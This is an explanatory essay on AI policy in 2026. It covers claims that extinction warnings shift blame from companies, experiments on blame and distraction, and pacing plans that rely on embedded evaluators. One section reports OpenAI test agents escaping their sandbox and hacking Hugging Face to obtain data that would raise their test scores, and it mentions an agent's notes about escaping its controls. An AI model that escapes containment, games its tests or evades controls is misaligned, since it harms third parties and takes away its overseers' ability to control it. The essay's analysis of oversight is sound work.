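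The 2023 statement, which called for new regulation, did not include the last claim, about existing law. That claim has become more common since. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that the companies are announcing plans to build "illegally dangerous products" and asking for remedies that would all take AI out of ordinary law: immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator just for AI, and a federal law that overrides state ones.

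Other critics of the industry think existing law falls short. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares the American approach to software full of hasty patches, because the government keeps applying laws written for other industries and purposes. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law should require safety measures during development, because this summer's attacks came from unreleased models.

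Different kinds of evidence bear on each claim:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame moves from people to machines | Readers who see "AI agents attacked a company" hold the developer less responsible than readers who see "OpenAI attacked a company" | Readers hold the developer equally responsible either way, or warnings of catastrophe make them angrier at companies |
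| Attention moves from present to future harm | News coverage, research money or new laws on present harms decline because talk of catastrophe grows | Both kinds of harm get more attention together |
| Companies gain control of their regulation | Rules follow the companies' drafts and are weaker than what lawmakers would otherwise have passed | Companies lose the important fights, or the rules cost them a lot |
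| Existing law would be enough | Victims win under ordinary negligence, product or consumer law once someone brings a case | Courts reject well-prepared cases because no law imposes a duty on the company |

The word "because" in the second row requires evidence of causation. If coverage of biased hiring software fell during a month of talk about extinction, the cause might have been an election that drew attention away from both subjects. The fourth row depends on why a case fails. A failure for lack of lawyers or officials would be consistent with the claim about existing law, but a failure because no legal duty exists would refute it.

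### Does the conclusion follow?

Suppose all four claims turned out to be true. The argument would still have some gaps.

If harm comes from companies' decisions, training a larger model is one of those decisions, and an enforced pause overrides it. Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulation to shape "the actions and choices of corporations", and a government moratorium on training would do that. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that it would reach only one kind of choice. That limit is a reason to add other rules to a pause, but it doesn't show that a pause protects companies.

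Many people support both slowing AI development and holding companies accountable. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter, defended it in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* partly by citing present harms that regulation would reduce, including discrimination and military drones that can kill. In its answers to common questions, the Future of Life Institute recognised harms including bias, misinformation and damage to workers. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, published two days after Amodei's first essay, called the proposed slowdown "at least a somewhat good development" and then spent much of the piece arguing for liability.

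A critic could answer that voters and legislators have limited time, so time spent on one subject is taken from the other. That may be true, but then the argument depends on the claim about attention, and the supposed conflict between pausing and accountability is really about legislative time. Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of a similar "Distraction Argument" and reject the assumption that attention is always zero-sum, although they accept that there could be some trade-offs. Their version has no premise about blame or existing law, so even a complete refutation of it would leave those two claims unanswered.

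The two sides were also closer in 2023 than either made it sound. The letter's signatories wrote that decisions about whether to build minds that might replace us "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her co-authors refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". These complaints are nearly the same, but the signatories made their first request to the tech leaders themselves. The critics had the stronger argument on this point, since it makes little sense to say that certain people should not be deciding and then ask them to decide differently.

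Steps 2 and 5 fit some proposals much better than others. Amodei's pacing plan would give frontier developers considerable influence over common standards, so critics have reason to worry about capture. MIRI's draft treaty would stop the same companies from training larger models, possibly for decades, and they have no obvious reason to want that. Sanders blames billionaires by name in the findings of the data-centre bill, so step 2 does not fit that proposal either.

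The first step, that harms follow from the acts of people and corporations, has a different weakness because it is true of almost every harm. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related "Argument from Human Frailty", according to which AI endangers humanity only through human failings, so correcting those failings would remove most of the need to study an AI takeover. They reply that any technological disaster can be traced back to somebody's bad decision. The premise is then trivially true and cannot help anyone choose a remedy. The first step has the same problem. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would also follow from the acts of people and corporations, so someone who expected either could use the same premise to argue for a ban.

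### The premise about future AI

If a critic who holds companies responsible for what they build came to believe that a company will probably train a model next year that could kill millions of people, that responsibility seems more like a reason to stop the company than to oppose stopping it. Critics who see a pause as a distraction usually do so because they also believe that the catastrophe is imaginary or very unlikely, and this belief does not follow from the view that companies should be accountable.

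Gebru holds this view openly, and told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist". So does Bender, who argued with the sociologist Alex Hanna in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography are the real threat, not an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Mitchell was a little more guarded. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given".

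Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position. They recognised a need to think about AI's long-term effects. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the letter's worries "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harm. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it.

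Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the 2023 signatories also cited, accepts that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but she told Reuters that it does not need human-level intelligence to make existential threats worse. Her research describes how present systems could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. A pause on models above GPT-4 would do little to reduce the risks from these systems.

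Biilmann, and MacCarthy and Beier, take the dangers of advanced AI seriously but want a different remedy. Biilmann hopes that liability will slow companies down by itself, because a business can't survive if its product keeps causing accidents. His example is Cruise, a robotaxi company that collapsed after one of its cars was in an accident with a pedestrian. California had also suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, so the collapse was not purely a market outcome. He admits that his approach relies on smaller accidents coming before any very large one. Someone who thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover will find that assumption far too risky, even if they believe strongly in corporate responsibility.

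People can doubt superintelligence and still care about what developers do. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence but objects to the "eccentric way" in which a few companies are pursuing it. That position could support rules on frontier development without any fear of extinction.

### Who gains from each position

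The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer. Musk helped found OpenAI, left on bad terms, and later started a competitor. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers who tested the distraction argument, also works for the institute.

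The critics also have interests. When Mitchell criticised the letter, she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models freely. Gebru runs an institute devoted to the harms of AI and has a new book about the industry. Biilmann's company uses the kind of software he would prefer the government not to regulate. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

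People's interests matter more when they use an argument for only half of what it implies. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports making AI companies pay for harm. He noticed in September that investors on the libertarian right had started using the same position to argue against regulation. One of them, David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump on AI, responded to the proposed slowdown with "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Marcus answered that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. When Senator Josh Hawley asked him in 2023 why Congress shouldn't just let people sue, he replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that nobody knew which laws applied to AI. If he is right, a company could agree to be liable for everything and still go years without paying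 anyone.

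## Whether the framing shifts blame and attention

Two of the critics' claims are about what people think, so experiments can test them. The first is that people blame companies less when writers describe AI as acting on its own. The second is that warnings of catastrophe make people care less about the harm AI already does. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case to compare with the experiments on blame, because some accounts described AI as acting on its own and others did not, and officials then had to decide whom to pursue.

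### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. Staff had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' true abilities. They ran two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, as agents, which are programs that can work through a long task without instructions at each step. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed much of what followed to the research model.

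OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a complaint against the company, which says that about 1,200 agents had been messaging one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were looking for data that would help them score better on their tests. OpenAI likewise says that the models were trying to solve the tests, and that nobody intended the attack.

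OpenAI trained the models, chose the tests and ran the sandbox, so nobody further along the supply chain shared the responsibility. The company also had some warning, because its agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in its internal systems in early July. OpenAI later concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

Officials began to act within weeks:

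- By 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
- Later in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
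- California announced a formal investigation the same month. It served its own subpoena in late September, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes.
- On 10 September, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a Senate investigation led by Josh Hawley.
- On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without permission. It did not ask for damages.
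- By 2 November, Delaware had served a subpoena too, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, as Baker (2026) wrote in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
- On 16 November, California sued.

The California case is the most serious of these. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, creating a public nuisance, deceiving the public about its safeguards, and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

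The state wants a court order, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, although the state may count violations differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order is probably the bigger threat.

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". It responded to California by pointing to the reports it had published and the organisations it had notified, and complained that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither lawsuit is a finding that OpenAI broke the law. According to CNBC, LASST's case seems to be the first known lawsuit that tries to make an AI company answer for damage done by agents it lost control of. Hugging Face itself has not joined the suit.

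### How writers named the attacker

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know which company's model was responsible until OpenAI came forward on 21 July (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

Writers had no such excuse by September, when Biilmann complained about the wording. He cited three reports by outside investigators, on Hugging Face and two other incidents. All three lead with what agents did, but he wanted them to name OpenAI. He argues that large teams carry out expensive training runs on purpose, so it is strange to write about them as if no human had been involved. He also notes that people readily credit humans with preventing disasters but rarely describe humans as causing them.

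The press was more mixed than Biilmann's examples suggest, though some of it fits his complaint well. Hawkins (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* that the agent "took it upon itself" to attack. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* described agents that "considered the risks of attack", and Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* also named the agent as the hacker.

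But Willison blamed OpenAI in a headline the day after the company came forward. In August, Slashdot's *Alabama Launches Investigation Into OpenAI's Hack of Hugging Face* (2026) carried a TechCrunch headline that did the same. By November, Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) was using the compromise wording "its AI system hacked into another company".

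A few headlines suggest that writers often borrowed the wording of whoever supplied the story, but they are too few to show which wording was more common. OpenAI wrote in its report that its models circumvented controls and that the tests ran "with certain safeguards disabled", a phrase that leaves out the people who disabled them. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) refers to "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) repeated the state's allegation that OpenAI had "endangered the public".

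Even the headlines about agents usually mentioned OpenAI. A reader of Hawkins's article might have thought the agent acted alone, but would almost certainly have known it was OpenAI's. The officials knew too, since all the subpoenas and both lawsuits targeted the company.

### Why people describe what the agents did

Biilmann's preferred wording, "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face", sounds as if someone at OpenAI decided to do it. A reader who believed that would expect the company to fire somebody, but the actual failure was that the company couldn't contain what it was testing. Anyone who wants to prevent a repeat has to know what the agents did, what they were trying to achieve and which warning signs staff could have seen.

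Naming the company as the actor doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released an experimental artificial intelligence model". According to OpenAI, nobody had released it. This difference matters a great deal in deciding whether a rule on released products would have helped.

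Describing the agents can also strengthen the case against the company. California argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Its lawyers support this by describing the models in the kind of language Biilmann dislikes, as systems that often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions". The fifteen attorneys general wanted OpenAI to keep the notes that one agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Those notes could help show what OpenAI's staff might have discovered, and when.

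Biilmann's objection is best read as a complaint about accounts that describe only what the agents did. Willison's short version of the story avoids this problem by including both OpenAI's actions and the model's: OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its guardrails off, and the model broke out.

A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own. LASST relied on this law in its complaint, writing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A company could still benefit if describing its AI in human terms made jurors or voters less angry with the company.

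Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, worried in an August 2025 essay that people would come to believe what he called "seemingly conscious AI" was conscious and campaign for its rights, and even its citizenship. Biilmann is concerned instead with who should answer for what a model does. The two concerns would overlap if a legislature made AI systems legal persons, because a court could then find the system itself at fault, and the victim would have a claim against a defendant with no money.

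### Experiments on blame

Wording can change how much people blame someone. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) recounts an experiment about a Mrs. Smith, who reaches for a napkin at dinner and starts a fire. Readers blamed her more, and wanted her to pay more, when they read that she toppled the candle than when they read that the candle toppled. Another team has since replicated the result.

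If companies are like Mrs. Smith, Biilmann is right to care about grammar. But many people blame AI systems, while few would ever blame a candle, so researchers have to find out whether blaming the AI makes people blame the company less.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, studied whether framing shifts blame after Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 320 judging from the statistics. Some read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted on its own. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction, while in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

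Participants who read about the AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The same thing happened when they divided $400,000 in rewards or fines, and it made no clear difference whether the outcome was good or bad.

That seems to count against the critics' claim, since the technologist is the character most like an AI developer. But the match is loose, because the artist in the story also trained the system, and OpenAI did the work of both the artist and the technologist in July. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the two versions of the story differed in what the AI did as well as in the words used for it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of language.

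Petersen and Almor came closer to testing the critics' claim. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other, the company had designed a system that generated a bad recommendation. The students then rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100.

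Petersen and Almor conclude that readers hold the company less responsible when the AI is the subject of the sentence. But the company's average rating was slightly higher in the version where the AI acted (72) than in the other (69). Their conclusion comes from a regression that also includes how much experience each student had with AI. In such a model, the effect of wording can depend on experience, so the main coefficient need not match the overall difference between the groups. The ratings were also far from normally distributed, which was a good reason to look beyond the averages. Still, a result that appears only in the regression, from 122 students and one story, is weak support for the claim. The students gave the company the highest average rating in both versions.

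The largest of these experiments found that anthropomorphic language had almost no effect on public perceptions of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about AI. Hou and colleagues had edited the articles into two versions. For example, one version described "how they think and make the decisions they do" when discussing language models, while the other described "the mechanisms behind them".

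Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. The researchers then compared how much the rankings had changed:

effect of the wording = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

The combined data from the articles about language models and those about recommendation systems favoured no effect on the responsibility of any of the three parties.

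The remaining 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe instead. After this single reading, they became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe, but their views of how responsible developers were did not noticeably change. The data were about three times as likely if there had been no shift in those views as if there had been one, which is only moderate evidence against a shift. This part of the experiment also had no comparison group, and the second survey asked about different harms from the first.

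Those 97 participants did use more human-like language for AI in their own writing afterwards, so the critics seem to be right that talk of catastrophe encourages people to describe AI as a being. But the experiment doesn't support their next claim, that describing AI this way leads people to hold developers less responsible.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reached a similar result by changing the AI's role in the story rather than the language. Participants still held developers causally responsible when the AI played the leading part. Giving the AI more agency changed their judgements of the AI and its human user, but not of the developer. When the story included a developer, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as they did without one.

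Users may have more reason than developers to worry about blame shifting to them. An AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so jurors have to assign any blame they would give it to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, chosen from four that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

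In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some of the blame to the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, it often went to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. This happened in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

Even a small shift of blame onto the victim can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror who had put the victim's fault at 10% raises it to 20% once the AI is removed from the list of parties to blame. Under the rule that subtracts the victim's share, the payment falls from $90,000 to $80,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

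Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI, so their experiment can't show that human-like language causes the leak. It does show how blaming the machine could help a company, at least when a user or a victim can take the blame. In the Hugging Face case there was no outside user, so any blame that jurors wanted to give the agents could go only to OpenAI or to Hugging Face, perhaps for its own security.

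On this evidence, the claim that human-like language protects AI companies from blame is mostly wrong for developers, at least after a single reading. The claim currently rests more on intuition than on data. However, none of these teams tested the exact comparison Biilmann cares about, between "AI agents attacked a company" and "OpenAI attacked a company". A small effect could also build up over years of headlines, a possibility that Hou and colleagues leave open.

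### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

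Participants then rated several kinds of harm. The table shows how the existential headlines changed their answers. Ratings of what AI could cause use a scale of 1 to 5, and the others use 1 to 10.

| Experiment | Participants | AI could cause existential harm | AI could cause immediate harm | Immediate harm is likely | Immediate harm would have a large impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | +0.28 | +0.18 | *Not reported* | *Not reported* |
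| May 2024 | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | *Not reported* | *Not reported* | +0.36 (not significant) | −0.42 (borderline) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | +0.25 | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected their significance tests for multiple comparisons. Only one of the numbers about immediate harm is negative, whereas most would be if distraction were common. That result just misses the usual cutoff for significance, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.051. It didn't reappear in the larger June experiment, though that was not an exact repeat because participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in June rated all of them.

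The title is therefore slightly stronger than the results. In the article, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. They also found that people were more worried about present harms to begin with. In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

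This is good evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, in which reading about extinction makes someone less concerned about biased hiring software. It is much weaker evidence about competition for attention, because participants rated each harm separately and could give both 9 out of 10. In their earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks, which does force a choice, but they use the separate ratings to test distraction in the article.

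The researchers also chose the headlines that everyone read, so the experiment left out the choices editors make about what to publish. A newspaper editor has to choose between a story about extinction and one about a man whom the police arrested because of faulty facial recognition. If the editor picks the extinction story, readers may never hear about the arrest, so their concern about it can't fall.

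Studies of news coverage can examine that stage, although establishing causes from them is difficult. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes. That finding does not show whether alarmist coverage displaces coverage of present harms.

The direction of causation is also hard to establish. Some critics think that talk of extinction increases the hype and investment around AI, which then draw attention away from its harms. Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, development then sped up, and the faster pace made more people worry about extinction. News coverage of all three would have grown together under either explanation.

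### Public concern, budgets and courts

The critics often worry less about ordinary readers than about institutions. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats the question of distraction as still contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's findings with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. These positions are compatible, because voters could care about biased hiring software as much as ever while their government spends its money on other things.

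Lawmakers have limited time, so the time they spend on one harm can reduce the time they have for others, whereas survey respondents can rate one harm as more serious without lowering their ratings of the rest. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and staff hours that a legislature gives to each kind of harm before and after a burst of warnings, such as the one in September 2026. They would also need to compare the changes with those for a subject the warnings didn't touch, perhaps data privacy.

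Enforcement budgets need to be counted separately, because a legislature can pass a law against algorithmic discrimination and then give the agency too few lawyers to enforce it. Court outcomes are even less closely tied to public opinion, because they depend on which duties the law imposes.

The Hugging Face case does give a few examples of officials using warnings about the future to pursue a company over something it had already done. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". California used OpenAI's own warnings against it, arguing that the company had talked about the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years and then ignored its own policies.

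Attorney General Rob Bonta made speed part of his accusation against OpenAI, although critics see the subject as a way of avoiding responsibility. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Bonta was treating the pace of development as a decision that one company had made and should answer for.

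A critic could fairly reply that this incident was unusual. It looked like science fiction, as Willison noted in his headline, and it was close to what people who fear a loss of control had been predicting, so their warnings very likely helped. A job applicant rejected by a biased program gets no such help, and the lawyers who spent the autumn on OpenAI's agents were not available to work on that applicant's case.

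Cases about more ordinary harms continued in the same year. Smalley notes that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over a product that the state says they knew could hurt consumers. Several other lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides and violence. These cases show that talk of catastrophe did not stop complaints about existing products, but they don't show how many more cases officials might have brought if they had heard less about superintelligence.

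## Who sets the pace and who enforces it

The critics also claim that AI companies use the debate about speed to gain control of their own regulation. That claim can be tested against three plans from the autumn of 2026: Amodei's September essay, the accord that six companies then signed with Trump, and the principles for Congress that Amodei published in November. The critics are largely right if the companies both set the limit and decide whether they have kept to it. But it is hard to call a plan self-regulation if it lets a government stop an unwilling company, even when a chief executive suggested the plan.

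### Four jobs

Slowing AI development involves four jobs: setting a limit, measuring how fast a company is moving, checking that the company is reporting honestly, and acting if it breaks the limit. The state does all four for speed limits on roads, but the AI plans divide them up differently.

| Job | Amodei's plan, 12 September | White House accord, 29 September | Amodei's principles, 30 November |
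|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government support; later, governments | *Empty* | Congress; an agency could lengthen the waiting period |
| Measure progress | Evaluators help to assess models and training | The company's own controls | The company's risk assessments; tests by government or licensed testers |
| Check the company | Embedded evaluators | An internal team, an outside auditor, a committee of the board | Embedded evaluators, required by law |
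| Impose a consequence | *Empty* | *Empty*, apart from the board's duty to see problems fixed | The government, by blocking a release, a training run or internal use |

In September, Amodei left most of the work to the companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to make its competitors do the same. None of his three steps includes a penalty. If an evaluator reported that a company was going too fast, the report would embarrass the company, but nobody would be responsible for stopping it.

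The accord has more layers of checking but no limit on speed, so a company could pass every check while doubling its rate of progress. Mascellino describes four layers: the company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Large banks organise their risk controls in much the same way.

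Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed to think it was enough, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Only the November principles give anyone the power to stop a company. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that a decision to block a model should follow "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, adds that auditors would stage mock cyberattacks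 to test whether a thief could steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work.

Amodei's request for a blocking power followed one that Anthropic made in June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Getting that power may be difficult. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, so supporters would need enough votes to override the president. Some states have their own laws on frontier developers, but for now the only national scheme for checking these companies is an accord with no legal force.

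### The speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit is the newest of the five principles. In the passage that Häggström reproduces, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human help or understanding, and that successor would build the next. Amodei thinks that AI can't do this yet but might soon, and that no company should let it.

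A waiting period falls between these extremes and doesn't require a regulator to classify every task. Suppose a company finishes training model B on 1 March, and B is much more capable than its predecessor, A. Under a 60-day wait, researchers could still use A to help design the next model, C. They could also use B to look for security flaws or to study B's own behaviour, but they could not use it to make C more capable until 30 April. This would give evaluators two months to find problems with B before it influenced C.

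Häggström doesn't think Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would achieve much. He assumes that six generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where people can no longer stop it, and that all progress halts during each wait:

6 generations × 14 days = 84 days

He considers both assumptions generous. The same calculation using Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. That is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk, while 84 days is far less. The real delay would be shorter either way, since researchers would keep working with the older model. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step", and the agency in his legal version could lengthen the wait substantially.

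A regulator would also have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. A tool that finds errors in training data could make the next model both safer and more capable. Nobody outside the company can see which model wrote a piece of research code, so enforcing the limit depends heavily on having evaluators inside it.

OpenAI proposed a limit of its own on the day Amodei published his principles. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Deutscher notes that they consider perplexity an important monitoring tool. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

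perplexity = exp(−average log-probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next)

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI for this measure. Developers can track it while a model is still training, whereas many other tests need a finished model. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can design a virus or will attack another company. The score also depends on the test text, so a regulator would not want the company alone to choose that text.

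### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

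Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which had been a victim of another developer's models and might end up inspecting Anthropic's. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

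OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if it held back a warning about a model until after the model's release.

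On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first big report under the new arrangement at Anthropic. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

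Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because explaining how Anthropic sped up could help others do the same. But it would justify hiding almost any detailed evidence about the pace of research, which is the evidence people would most need to check under a pacing scheme. Readers of the public report have to trust METR about a great deal. A regulator with the unredacted version would not have to, and Amodei's November principles provide for companies to share sensitive information about incidents with evaluators or regulators.

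### Bank examiners and Arthur Andersen

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing tech executives' manifestos, argues that this comparison leaves out the government's role, which he considers the most important part. He says the supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and banks cooperate because they could face heavy fines. Without the government, he says, the arrangement looks more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen as well.

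Karpf also worries that an evaluator who earns $80,000 for doing similar work at the next desk to an Anthropic employee will eventually apply for a job at the company. He keeps seeing it advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators are paid as much as employees, Karpf expects the money to come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. The company has said that evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially. Evaluators could still hope for a future job there, but a compulsory gap before they could join would help. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

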